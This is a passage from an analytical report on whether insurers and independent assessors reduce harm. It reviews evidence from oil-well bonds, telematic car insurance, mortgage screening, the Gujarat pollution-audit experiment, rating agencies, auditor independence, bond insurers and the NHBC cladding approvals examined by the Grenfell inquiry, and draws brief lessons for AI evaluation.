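The accident and violation figures rest on a weaker method than the exit figures. Both events were too rare to compare month by month, so Boomhower compared several years before the law with several years after it, and anything else that changed around 2001 could have contributed. Most of the other rule changes in Texas at the time were procedural. Large operators are a better check, because they faced the same oil prices and regulators but had never been able to escape their liabilities as easily as small ones. According to the American Economic Association's research summary *Risky business*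 (2019), violations fell noticeably among small drillers but did not change meaningfully among large ones.

The result for blowouts is harder to believe. A comparison with Louisiana reduces the estimated fall to 51 per cent, with a margin of error from about 5 to 97 per cent. A blowout can cost tens of millions of dollars, but an insurer with a $25,000 bond at stake had little more reason to worry about one than about a few unplugged wells. The fall in blowouts also began around June 2001, when the law passed, months before anybody had to comply. Operators may have improved early to get cheaper bonds, as Boomhower acknowledges.

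The evidence on orphan wells is much stronger because the bond was large relative to the cost of plugging a well. At the state's estimate of $2 per foot, plugging a well of average depth cost $6,600, so a $25,000 bond would pay for nearly four. Small operators with a few wells could no longer leave most of the cost to the public.

Some of the improvement came from bad operators leaving. In the 2015 version of the research, operators that left had committed 42 per cent more violations per well than those that stayed. But violations also fell by about 16 per cent among the operators that stayed, compared with 19 per cent overall, so most of the fall came from changes within surviving firms. Both estimates are imprecise. Boomhower's data cover operators and their wells, not insurers, so they cannot show whether any insurer inspected a well or only checked the applicant's credit and record.

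The published paper says that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. More recent research suggests that wells often move the other way. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026), in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue American wells were especially likely to pass to companies with lower revenue, and that wells were less likely to be plugged after a transfer. A company can therefore avoid a clean-up by selling the well to a buyer who will never be able to pay for the clean-up. A bond prevents this only if it is large enough to cover the clean-up whoever owns the well.

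### Drivers who agreed to monitoring

*Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) comes closer to measuring what an insurer achieves by watching its clients, which neither the tank study nor the well study measures. Jin and Vasserman studied a large American car insurer that invited new customers to plug a device into their cars for up to six months. The device recorded mileage, night driving, speed and harsh braking, and the insurer used the results to adjust later premiums. The data cover more than a million drivers in 22 states between 2012 and 2016.

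Jin and Vasserman compared the same drivers before and after the monitoring device came off, and used unmonitored customers to allow for other changes over time. Simply comparing monitored drivers with unmonitored ones would exaggerate the effect if safer drivers are more likely to volunteer. Monitored drivers made 23 per cent fewer claims during the monitoring period than afterwards. The device was in use for an average of only 142 days, so they estimate that a full six months of monitoring would cut claims by about 30 per cent. When they repeated the test on later periods, when nobody was monitored, they found no difference in trend between the two groups.

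The study also shows how much selection can distort a simple comparison. In the first six months, monitored drivers made about 0.014 fewer claims each than unmonitored drivers with the same characteristics. Safer driving under monitoring explains 0.009 of that gap, or 64 per cent, and the rest arose because the monitored drivers were already safer. Crediting the whole gap to monitoring would overstate its effect by more than half. The safety records of insured boilers and well-protected mills may contain a similar exaggeration, though nobody knows how large it is.

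An insurer can profit from monitoring drivers even if nobody drives more carefully. After monitoring ended, drivers with the best fifth of scores made 60 per cent fewer claims than unmonitored customers, while those with the worst fifth made 40 per cent more. The insurer could improve its loss ratio by giving the first group discounts and charging the second group more.

Only 10 to 20 per cent of new customers completed the programme, and people who could not easily change how they drove may have stayed out, so the effect on a typical driver is probably smaller. The study also cannot separate the effect of the financial reward from the effect of being watched. The average renewal discount was only about 7 per cent, but the device beeped at bad driving and the insurer sent reminders. An evaluator that sold no insurance could have provided the same beeps and reminders.

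Another study of monitored drivers, by Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2017), used the sensor readings themselves and found that people drove more safely after signing up. The sensors recorded only drivers who chose the programme, so the study has no data on how other customers drove over the same months.

In Jin and Vasserman's data, drivers did not stay as careful after the monitoring device was removed. A new tank keeps preventing leaks after the insurer stops checking, but a habit may not last. If AI safety depends more on staff following procedures than on one-off repairs, an annual evaluation could lead staff to follow them carefully around the time of the evaluation and less carefully during the rest of the year.

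The insurer paid for accidents whether or not it monitored the driver, so the study tests what monitoring adds when the insurer is already financially exposed. It is the only one of these studies in which one firm clearly both insured and monitored. But it compared the insurer's monitoring with no monitoring at all, so it doesn't show whether an outside firm would have monitored drivers just as well.

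Jin and Vasserman's study does support one argument for letting an insurer keep its findings private. They modeled what would happen in the market if the insurer had to share its data with rivals. In their model, the insurer would monitor fewer drivers, because competitors could use the data to win the safe ones without paying to find them. Abraham and Schwarcz raised this problem about insurers' investment in loss prevention, and the insurer in this study avoided it by keeping its data secret.

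### Lenders that could sell their loans

Mortgage lending provides the most direct test of whether an assessor takes less care when it bears less of the loss. A lender judges whether a borrower will repay, and it bears the losses from its mistakes unless it sells the loan to investors, who then bear most of them. Before the 2008 crisis, American lenders sold many of their riskier mortgages through securitisation, in which a bank bundles loans and sells investors a claim on the repayments.

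Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, used a rule of thumb in this market that made loans to borrowers with credit scores of 620 or more easier to sell than loans to those just below. A borrower with a score of 621 is almost the same risk as one with 619, and should if anything default slightly less often. Yet among the loans that lenders sold, those just above 620 defaulted about 10 to 25 per cent more often than those just below. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders had checked borrowers less carefully when they expected to sell the loan. The difference appeared only where the lender's own enquiries mattered, as with borrowers who supplied little proof of income.

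Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, dispute the origin of the 620 cutoff. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy mortgages, had advised lenders to look more closely at applicants with credit scores below 620. Bubb and Kaufman argue that lenders adopted the cutoff for their own checks, and that it would have produced a jump in defaults even if they had kept every loan.

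Suppose a detailed check costs a lender $500 and saves it an average of $600 on applicants with a credit score of 610, $500 at 620 and $400 at 630. A lender that intends to keep every loan will check applicants below 620 and approve those above 620 without a check. Unchecked borrowers at 621 will default more often than checked borrowers at 619, even though the lender bears the whole loss in both cases. This jump would show that checking reduces defaults, but not that selling loans makes lenders check less.

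Bubb and Kaufman found that data on individual loans fitted this explanation better. Their argument removes the best evidence that lenders were less careful with loans they planned to sell, because the comparison at 620 no longer isolates the effect of selling, but it does not show that lenders were equally careful. They also thought that loan buyers knew lenders might be less careful and tried to limit the danger, as insurers might when a managing general agent chooses clients on their behalf. The most important prediction for a combined firm with a small retention is that it will inspect less, which is plausible in theory but still lacks a clean test.

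### When more insurance meant more deaths

Moving losses to an insurer can also make people less careful. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) covers American states from 1970 to 1998, when many of them made car insurance compulsory. The laws reduced the number of uninsured drivers, and the paper estimates that the extra insurance increased road deaths. Deaths also rose where states adopted no-fault rules, which limit drivers' liability for the accidents they cause.

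The estimate depends on the assumption that compulsory insurance laws affected deaths only by getting more drivers insured. States that passed such laws may have differed in other ways, such as how fast traffic was growing or how strictly police enforced speed limits. Comparing each state with itself over time removes only the differences that don't change.

If the estimate is right, it fits the other results quite well. An insurer's exposure seems to reduce harm when the insurer can observe the risk and charge for it, and can increase harm when it cannot. Car insurers in those years knew a driver's age, address and accident record but had no device in the car. Drivers who bought cover because the law required it transferred the cost of hurting other people to a company that could not see how they drove. In Michigan, the insurers could see most of what mattered about a tank before they set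 the price.

None of these studies compares a combined firm with an equally exposed insurer that hires an outside inspector. They also don't change who chooses and pays the assessor while keeping exposure the same, which an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat did.

| What changed | Whose exposure changed | Did anyone inspect? | Did harm fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan closed its fuel-tank fund, 1995 | Private insurers replaced the state, and owners began to pay according to risk | State inspectors, before and after; insurers relied mainly on facts about the tanks | Yes; the extra fall in leaks was about 23% of the starting rate |
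| Texas required bonds from all well operators, 2002–03 | Operators and their insurers took on costs that the state had borne | Insurers checked finances and records; site visits unknown | Yes for orphan wells, probably for violations, uncertain for blowouts |
| A car insurer offered monitoring, 2012–16 | The insurer's did not; drivers' later premiums came to depend on how they drove | Yes, the insurer, through a device | Yes, claims fell by about 30% for a full period of monitoring |
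| Mortgages became easier to sell at a credit score of 620 | Lenders could more easily pass on losses | Yes, the lenders | No, defaults were 10–25% higher above the line, for disputed reasons |
| States made car insurance compulsory, 1970–98 | Insurers took on costs that uninsured drivers or their victims had borne | Not how people drove | No, estimated road deaths rose |

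## What audit markets show about assessors paid by those they assess

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In 2009 the state's pollution regulator let a team of economists change this for about half the eligible factories around two cities. The auditors sold no insurance and never had to pay for pollution they missed, so the results show the effect of ending assessors' dependence on their clients without making them share their clients' losses.

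### The Gujarat experiment

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant in certain polluting industries had to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the regulator. The court anticipated the conflict of interest, so an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years running, and the regulator could ban firms that filed false reports.

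*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that these safeguards did little. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, some auditors probably did not take the samples at all.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 at random for a new system and left 240 under the old one. In the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers linked pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose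 readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system, which allowed a direct comparison.

| Estimated share of pollution readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
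| According to the re-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap (false passes) | 29 points | 5 points |

Auditors under the old system tended to report that a plant had only just passed, perhaps because a very low reading would have looked odd. For airborne particles, 73 per cent of their readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. Only 19 per cent of the re-checks fell in that range, and 59 per cent were over the limit.

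Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a passing reading at plants in the new system than at plants in the old one. The new system therefore did not work only by attracting more honest firms.

A survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants in the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28 per cent fall. This result is less certain than the one on false passes. The margin of error runs from almost no effect to about double the estimate, and capping the most extreme 1 per cent of readings shrinks the estimate by nearly half. Duflo and colleagues think those readings are genuine because the plants had long records of violations.

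Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, probably because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10 per cent where it was less than 50 per cent over.

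The team also doubled the number of government inspections at some plants, from about two a year to four. These plants neither chose nor paid their inspectors. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the team's report to a funder, gives preliminary results showing more citations for violations but no significant fall in pollution. Independent inspections evidently do little to reduce pollution if violations are rarely penalized.

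The new audit system changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show the effect of random assignment alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other, because plants could still shop for a lenient auditor if fees were fixed but assignment wasn't random, and a randomly assigned auditor could still take a bribe if nobody re-checked the work. There are some clues about the separate effects in when auditors' reports changed. Auditors in the new system reported higher pollution from the first season, before the bonuses existed, and their readings jumped again when the bonuses began. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system after engineers had recently re-checked their work there.

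The bonuses put financial pressure on auditors, since one in the bottom quarter earned 17,500 rupees ($350) less per audit than one in the top half. But the bonuses depended on whether readings were right, and an auditor who missed a dangerous discharge owed nothing to the people downstream. Auditors also faced this pressure more often than an insurer would. Each reading in Gujarat had a 20 per cent chance of being re-checked within weeks, while a missed defect in the earlier model of a combined firm had a 5 per cent chance of causing a claim each year.

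Gujarat extended random assignment of auditors to the whole state in 2015, using software that gives officials and auditors no discretion over who audits which plant. Plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price, according to J-PAL. A plant that can choose neither the auditor nor the fee has little to bargain with, so letting clients choose their auditors may do more damage than having clients pay them.

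India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change has since issued the national Environment Audit Rules (2025). One rule requires auditors to be assigned at random, but two others still refer to audits that the audited party assigns, and the rules leave fees to later guidelines. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that unclear lines of authority and poor transparency could undermine the auditors' credibility.

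### Ratings that issuers could shop for

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Before 2008, a bank selling mortgage-backed securities could ask several agencies for a provisional opinion and then hire the one that offered the best rating. The agencies it turned down earned little or nothing.

When issuers shop among agencies for the best rating, published ratings are inflated even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each make an unbiased estimate, with a typical error of one notch (one step on the rating scale). If the issuer always publishes the highest estimate, the published rating will be about 0.85 of a notch too high on average. Generous agencies also win more business, which pressures strict ones to relax their standards.

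Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of this conflict. Griffin and Tang (2011) examined one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt divided into slices of different risk. The team that monitored existing ratings judged these securities more accurately than the team that handled new business, and the difference between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. The agency's staff therefore had better information than its new ratings reflected.

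The other study, by Strobl and Xia (2011), compared ratings of the same companies by an agency paid by issuers and one paid by investors. The two agencies disagreed more when the issuer-paid one appeared to have more business at stake. The agencies may also have used different methods, but that would not obviously explain why they disagreed more when more business was at stake.

In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required issuers to pay for ratings up front, so an agency could earn a fee even if it didn't win the deal. Issuers could still choose which agency to approach next time.

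Another idea is to pay agencies in the securities they rate, which would give them exposure without making them insurers, but a stake the size of the fee can be too small to deter inflated ratings. Suppose an agency rates a $500 million bond issue and takes its $500,000 fee in those bonds. An inflated rating lets the issuer sell at full price bonds that are worth 10 per cent less. Investors lose $50 million and the agency loses $50,000. If a lower rating would have cost the agency three more deals with that issuer, worth $1.5 million in fees, the agency still gains by inflating the rating. It would have to hold $15 million of the bonds, 3 per cent of the issue, before its loss matched those fees.

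Holding the bonds would also make the agency slower to downgrade them, since a downgrade would reduce the value of its own investment. A larger stake also does not guarantee good judgement. Bond insurers promised to cover defaults and still misjudged many of the same securities.

### Why an auditor may not own shares in its client

A company's auditor checks its accounts on behalf of investors, but the company hires and pays the auditor. Independence rules are meant to limit the harm from this arrangement, and one of the oldest bans auditors from having a financial interest in a client. If an auditor owned shares worth $2 million and an accounting error had inflated their price by a quarter, exposing the error would cost the auditor $400,000.

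An insurer, by contrast, loses money when the accounts turn out to be wrong. But once it has sold a policy, it may have the motive described earlier for keeping quiet about old errors.

| The assessor's financial interest | If it finds an error before the accounts come out | If it finds an old error later |
|---|---|---|
| Owns shares in the client | Better off if the error stays hidden | Better off if the error stays hidden |
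| Earns a fee from the client | Risks losing the client by insisting on a correction | Also risks a lawsuit over its earlier audit |
| Has yet to sell the client's investors cover | Better off if the client corrects it | Does not apply |
| Already covers the client's investors | Better off if the client corrects new accounts quietly | May be better off if the error stays hidden |

India's new rules for environmental auditors forbid any financial interest in the audited project, including a reasonable expectation of financial gain. A firm that combined auditing and underwriting would probably break these rules if it hoped to sell insurance to a project it audited.

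Auditors can also become dependent on clients by selling them other services. The law professor Cunningham (2004) recounts in *Choosing Gatekeepers* that American audit firms expanded into consulting and other work from the 1980s. If a client pays $5 million a year for its audit and $15 million a year for advice, an auditor who offends it risks losing all $20 million.

After a series of audit failures, including at the energy company Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The Act banned auditors from selling their audit clients eight types of service, including bookkeeping, valuation and actuarial work. It also gave a committee of the company's board the power to hire and fire the auditor, required a new lead audit partner every five years, and created a public body to review auditors, who had previously reviewed each other. Congress did not require companies to change audit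 firms, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, testified in favour of such a requirement.

Studies disagree about whether audits got worse when auditors also sold their clients other services, such as consulting. The effect is hard to isolate because companies choose how much consulting to buy. A company with messy accounts may buy more of it, which would make consulting look harmful even if it isn't. Consulting may also teach the auditor things that improve the audit. For a combined firm, insurance is another such service, but unlike consulting, it commits the firm to pay if something goes wrong.

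Lawsuits can make auditors pay for some of the losses from bad audits. Investors can sue over a negligent audit of the accounts used to sell new shares, but those who trade existing shares generally have to show fraud. Since 1995 auditors have often had to pay only their own share of the loss. Cunningham notes that their malpractice insurance covers all of a firm's clients together and does not reflect the risk of any one audit. A careless audit may therefore do little to raise the firm's premium.

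Reformers have proposed making auditors pay either a fixed share of investors' losses or a multiple of the audit fee. If false accounts cost investors $2 billion and the yearly fee was $5 million, the auditor would owe $100 million under a 5 per cent share or $50 million under a tenfold multiple. The larger sum is a stronger deterrent but is more likely to bankrupt the auditor, and large companies had fewer than a dozen firms to choose from. Whether heavier liability would produce better audits is uncertain. Congress changed the liability rules for the whole country at once in 1995, so no similar American companies remained under the old rules for comparison.

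### Insurers that would hire the auditor

The accounting professor Joshua Ronen proposed taking the choice of auditor away from companies altogether. Ronen (2003), in *Financial Statement Insurance*, starts from the run of corrected accounts that preceded Enron's bankruptcy in 2001. Companies would buy insurance that compensated investors for losses from false accounts, and the insurer would hire the auditor. Cunningham later worked out how this could operate under American law:

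1. Late in the year before the cover begins, the company asks insurers for quotes.
2. An insurer hires an auditor to review the company's finances, controls and industry. It then offers a certain amount of cover at a certain price.
3. Shareholders vote to take the maximum cover on offer, a smaller amount that the managers recommend, or none. If they choose none, the company hires its own auditor as before.
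4. If they choose cover, the insurer's auditor carries out a full audit. The policy takes effect only if the auditor gives the accounts a clean opinion, meaning one without reservations.
5. The audit report discloses the amount of cover and the premium.
6. If the accounts prove false, the insurer pays investors up to the policy limit. In Ronen's version, an independent expert decides how much they lost.

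The insurance would replace the company's and the auditor's liability to investors, though investors could still sue the directors. The insurer could sue the auditor for a negligent audit.

This would change who chooses the assessor and who bears the loss, but it would not require a combined firm. The insurer could hire an ordinary audit firm, which would depend on the insurer for many audits. The audit firm would therefore worry much less about offending one company's managers than about disappointing the insurer.

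Publishing the premium is meant to put pressure on managers. Suppose two similar companies with clean audit opinions each buy $100 million of cover, one for $400,000 and the other for $1.6 million. Investors would learn that an insurer with money at stake thinks the second company's accounts are about four times as risky, which the audit opinions would not show. Dontoh and Ronen, in *Financial Statements Insurance*, argue that every company would want a better audit to lower its premium. Cunningham is more cautious about comparing premiums, since they also depend on deductibles and other terms that vary between policies.

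Under the proposal, the company still chooses the insurer, so insurers might compete by hiring lenient auditors. Cunningham accepts that this risk is real but thinks it is smaller than the present one, because the insurer pays for mistakes. Companies might also have to change insurers regularly, as they now have to change audit partners. The scheme is optional and managers have to propose it, so those with something to hide could stay out, at least until investors began to treat that as a bad sign.

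The auditor would also have a new reason to approve the accounts. A clean opinion would bring the policy into force and shift liability to the insurer, while a critical opinion would leave the auditor facing investors' lawsuits under the old rules. Cunningham answers that the insurer would supervise the auditor and would not allow a clean opinion it distrusted. According to the magazine CFO, Ronen would let the company negotiate new terms if the auditor refused to give a clean opinion. Cunningham points out that shareholders would not have voted for those terms and that there would be little time for another vote.

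The law professor John Coffee raised the problem of errors that come to light after the policy starts. Suppose the insurer's auditor discovers an old error that would lead to $50 million of claims, and there is a one in four chance that anyone else will find it. Staying silent costs the insurer $12.5 million on average. Cunningham suggests fining insurers a multiple of the claims they hid and imprisoning the staff responsible. In this example, the insurer's total bill if caught would have to reach $200 million before silence was no longer cheaper than disclosure. Cunningham also argues that accounting errors tend to grow, so an insurer that waits may face a larger claim.

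Fraud is a further difficulty because managers who falsify their accounts will probably also lie when they apply for the insurance, which would normally let the insurer refuse to pay. Investors would then get nothing in the cases that worried them most. Cunningham would have federal law set minimum terms for these policies and limit the insurer's defences. But this would increase potential payouts, and a wave of frauds like the one around 2001 could then threaten the insurers.

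In *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, Mayhew and Pike (2004) ran experimental markets in which they varied who could hire and fire the auditor. Auditors compromised their independence less often when investors had that power than when managers did. The experiment did not test insurance, so it supports taking the choice of auditor away from managers whether or not anyone insures the accounts.

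No country seems to have tried financial statement insurance. In the United States it would have needed changes to federal securities law and auditing standards, and those changes would have had to fit with state insurance laws. Large insurance brokers told Cunningham that they were interested but had too little information to model the risk, and little incentive to try while the legal obstacles remained. Lawmakers had no priced policies to examine. Congress had also just passed Sarbanes-Oxley, and many people wanted to see first whether it worked. In 2014, when Ronen's plan was still only a proposal, The Economist called it "the most elegant solution" to the auditor's conflict of interest, in an article quoted by NYU Stern's *Prof. Joshua Ronen on accounting reform* (2014).

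### How far a change of paymaster can go

Gujarat eliminated about four-fifths of false passes without any underwriting. It paid about 21,000 rupees ($420) more per audit than plants had, plus the cost of re-checks. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant and total costs of $1,300, including the plants' spending on cleaner equipment. A fairer comparison for combined firms would be an evaluator that somebody else assigns, pays and re-checks. Their supporters usually compare them with one that the client chooses and pays.

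Other markets could not copy the Gujarat system exactly. Two scholars have proposed assigning financial auditors by lottery, and Cunningham objects that auditors would have less reason to do excellent work if it brought them no extra clients. The accuracy bonus dealt with this problem in Gujarat, where a second engineer could check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney. But two competent accountants can disagree about what a doubtful loan is worth, so a bonus for matching the re-check might mainly reward conventional opinions. Auditors also need time to understand a large company's books, which is why Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in complex industries.

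AI evaluation includes both kinds of work. A second evaluator could easily run the same complaints through the retailer's refund agent and count the wrong promises, as long as the developer had not changed the model. Whether the developer manages its risks well is more a matter of judgement, and two evaluators might reasonably disagree.

A re-check also finds only the mistakes that the second assessor knows how to look for. Gujarat's engineers used the same equipment as the auditors to measure the same pollutants. An auditor whose pay depended on matching them had no reason to look for a poison missing from the official list, but an insurer that covered the neighbours' illnesses would have, because it would have to pay whether or not the poison was listed. Exposure to losses is therefore most likely to add to the benefits of independent selection when the danger is unfamiliar but likely to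 produce claims that the insurer can afford.

Independent selection also needs somebody with the power to impose it. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that failed to file an audit, yet about three in ten plants in the experiment filed none each year. Some had closed or claimed to be exempt, but the researchers suspect that the plants that did not file included especially dirty ones. AI developers mostly choose their own auditors and can usually refuse an audit, so a voluntary version of the Gujarat system would probably miss many of the developers that most needed checking.

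## Assessors who carried the losses and still failed

Gujarat's auditors improved once they stopped depending on the plants they checked, although none of them ever paid for pollution. Bond insurers, Britain's largest provider of new-home warranties and American cyber insurers all let serious dangers through, even though they had promised to cover some of the losses they failed to foresee. Their clients still chose and paid them.

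Neither famous failures nor FM's success is a good guide to how often assessors who carry the losses fail. Bond insurers had few large losses from the 1970s until 2007, so a researcher picking examples in 2006 might well have listed them as a success. The details of the failures are still useful because they show why having money at stake was not enough.

### Bond insurers and the mortgage crash

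A bond insurer promises investors that it will pay the interest and principal on time if the borrower does not. It assesses each bond before guaranteeing it and bears the loss if it misjudges the risk. Ambac and MBIA, two of the largest, built their business on the bonds of American towns and states. They later also guaranteed mortgage securities, including collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), the sliced bundles of debt that the rating agencies also misjudged.

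Investors valued the guarantee because the insurers had the highest credit rating, which then applied to every bond they guaranteed. The insurers charged little for the guarantee and held little capital to back it. *MBIA, Ambac* (2008), a post on the financial blog Naked Capitalism, puts Ambac's yearly premium at 0.21 per cent of its exposure and its promised payments at $143 for every dollar of capital. At that ratio, losses of 0.7 per cent of the promised payments would have used up the capital.

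Guaranteeing bonds worth many times an insurer's capital is less reckless than it looks if the bonds fail independently. Suppose an insurer with $1 million of capital guarantees 143 bonds of $1 million each and collects $300,000 a year in premiums. Each bond has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming worthless in any year. The average total loss is the same whether the bonds fail separately or together, but the insurer pays far less of it if they fail together, because it can't pay out more money than it has.

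| How the bonds fail | Average yearly loss | Insurer pays, on average | Investors lose, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | $143,000 | $136,000 | $7,000 |
| All together, one year in 1,000 | $143,000 | $1,300 | $141,700 |

In the second row, the insurer pays $1.3 million of a $143 million loss and goes bankrupt. Although it formally kept the whole risk, it bears less than 1 per cent of the average loss. A check that halved the chance of collapse would save the insurer $650 a year and investors about $71,000. The insurer would also lose its future profits in a collapse, so its real incentive is somewhat stronger than $650 a year.

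Mortgage securities behaved much more like the second row. Defaults rose across the United States at the same time, and many of the CDOs consisted mainly of other mortgage securities, so guaranteeing more of them hardly spread the risk. Ambac's annual report for 2009 records losses of almost $10 billion in 2007 and 2008 on its credit derivatives, the contracts through which it guaranteed CDOs. Ambac earned $1.9 billion in premiums over those two years. Some of the losses reflected market prices rather than claims Ambac was certain to pay, and the report records a gain of $3.8 billion on the derivatives in 2009.

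The insurers' own forecasts changed quickly. In the third quarter of 2008 alone, Ambac raised its estimate of credit losses by $2.5 billion and reported a net loss of $2.4 billion, according to *Ambac and MBIA record heavy Q3 losses* in the trade publication Risk.net. MBIA lost $806.5 million that quarter, compared with $36.6 million a year earlier.

They also seem to have checked too few of the underlying loans. According to HousingWire, MBIA later said it had found ineligible mortgages in pools it had insured, and it sued the two largest sellers to recover its losses. MBIA had an interest in blaming the sellers, but if it was right, checking a decent sample of loans before signing would probably have exposed the problem.

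Much of the loss fell on the banks and investors who had bought the guarantees. In July 2008, Merrill Lynch gave up its guarantees from another insurer, XL Capital Assurance, on CDOs with a gross value of $3.74 billion. Merrill accepted $500 million for guarantees it had valued at $1 billion a month earlier, according to *Ambac clears deck of $1.4 billion CDO-squared*. A former industry insider, writing for the risk software firm Kamakura, valued the failed insurers' policies at about ten cents for each dollar owed. In November 2009 Ambac warned that it could run out of cash by the second quarter of 2011, Euromoney reported.

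The damage also threatened people who had never bought a mortgage security. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond Insurers* describes how losses on subprime mortgages spread through the financial system. The insurers also guaranteed other kinds of bonds, so a cut in an insurer's rating could lower those bonds' ratings. The Congressional Research Service reported that by February 2008 regulators and market participants had raised the idea of a rescue.

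The best explanation for this failure is that the insurers modeled correlated losses badly. Their shareholders lost heavily, which suggests that the managers were more mistaken than cynical. Commercial pressure may have made things worse. Naked Capitalism argues that the insurers accepted only a fraction of a premium that was already too low. An assessor that thinks a danger is remote won't spend much looking for it, however large a share of the loss it would bear.

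### The warranty provider that approved combustible walls

The National House Building Council (NHBC) sells warranties on new British homes. Through a subsidiary, it also checks that buildings comply with regulations, a job called building control. Developers can choose a private inspector such as NHBC for this or use the local council. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) says NHBC supplied over 80 per cent of warranties on newly built properties and did about 60 per cent of the housing work handled by private inspectors.

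The Grenfell Tower Inquiry investigated the fire that killed 72 people in a London tower block in June 2017. It examined the National House Building Council (NHBC) because of NHBC's influence on housebuilding, although NHBC had not inspected or insured the tower's refurbishment. The inquiry found that NHBC had approved many other tall buildings with combustible material in their walls. Different parts of NHBC issued the warranties and did the building control, but one technical department oversaw both.

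NHBC's Buildmark warranty made it pay for some of its inspectors' mistakes. From the third year to the tenth, the warranty covers repairs to physical damage caused by defects. It also covers repairs where a breach of certain building regulations puts the occupants in present or imminent danger, but only if NHBC did the building control, according to a Financial Ombudsman Service decision. If NHBC wrongly approved a dangerous wall, it could therefore owe money that it would not have owed if a council had approved it.

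NHBC could face large claims. It typically limits the total payout for a new home to the purchase price, up to £1 million, according to its *Take a look at our Buildmark video library*. Oxford Law Blogs (2021) describes a claim of more than £2 million for fire safety defects in a London development of 56 flats, or about £36,000 a flat. A housing association claimed £3.6 million for an eight-storey block with combustible external walls. The claimants in both cases alleged that NHBC had failed to engage with them properly.

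Most of the inquiry's criticism concerns K15, a plastic foam insulation made by Kingspan. Government guidance said that insulation in buildings over 18 metres tall should be of limited combustibility, unless the developer had evidence that the complete wall had passed a full-scale fire test. K15 was combustible, and for years Kingspan had only one successful test, done in 2005 on a wall with a masonry backing, which applied only to identical walls. NHBC's inspectors routinely accepted K15 in other tall buildings, relying on a flawed product certificate and Kingspan's assurances.

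NHBC employed no specialist fire engineers after 2008, and had no in-house fire expertise until an employee, John Lewis, finished a master's degree in 2013. That November, Lewis told the building control manager that most of the schemes NHBC was approving had steel frames, so it should not be accepting Kingspan's K15 foam if it meant to follow the guidance. None of his colleagues disagreed, but NHBC kept accepting K15. In January 2014, Kingspan's staff showed NHBC a video of a blowlamp being used on a piece of the foam. Lewis did not think this was a robust way to establish that the product was suitable, but NHBC continued its approvals.

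In February 2015 NHBC finally demanded proper evidence, and Kingspan's lawyers threatened to sue. The new policy applied only to projects that had begun the approval process since January 2014, and NHBC still took Kingspan's word for older ones. Lewis agreed at the inquiry that K15 had been no less combustible before the cutoff than after it.

NHBC relaxed its position again in July 2016, when it issued a note listing common types of wall it would approve without a separate fire assessment, including some with K15 behind aluminium composite panels. The inquiry said the note "drove a coach and horses through the guidance." NHBC withdrew it two weeks after the Grenfell fire.

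NHBC's witnesses told the inquiry that NHBC had relied on a certificate from an accredited body, had no information that K15 was unsafe, and could not demand more than the regulations required. Lewis and the head of technical services denied that customers' likely anger had influenced the decision to keep accepting K15. The inquiry did not find their denials credible, because a surveyor had warned in November 2013 that refusing K15 would cause a major problem with customers. The building control manager eventually accepted that customers' likely reaction had been a motive.

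The inquiry did not analyse why the warranty failed to counteract this pressure, but timing is a likely explanation. A developer who had to redesign a wall would complain at once, while a dangerous wall might not lead to a claim before the cover ended after ten years. If NHBC thought a block had a 1 per cent chance of producing a £2 million claim in that time, the expected cost of approving it would be £20,000, which could easily be less than the profit from a developer with several more blocks to build. Buildmark also paid for repairs to homes, so its claims bill did not reflect the deaths that a fire could cause.

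NHBC's past approvals made the problem worse. In August 2014 it asked Kingspan for a letter of comfort from a testing organisation, to protect everyone's position until more test results arrived. The inquiry took this as a sign that NHBC knew it was open to criticism and possibly to claims. In 2015 NHBC reviewed tall buildings that were being built or soon would be, but its board decided not to tell earlier customers that it had approved combustible insulation, which the inquiry called irresponsible.

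The board stayed silent partly because it trusted the product certificate, and the inquiry did not blame the warranty. Still, a warning could have led owners to claim under Buildmark, so NHBC's exposure gave it a reason to keep quiet. The earlier model predicted this drawback of exposure for defects an insurer finds after selling the cover.

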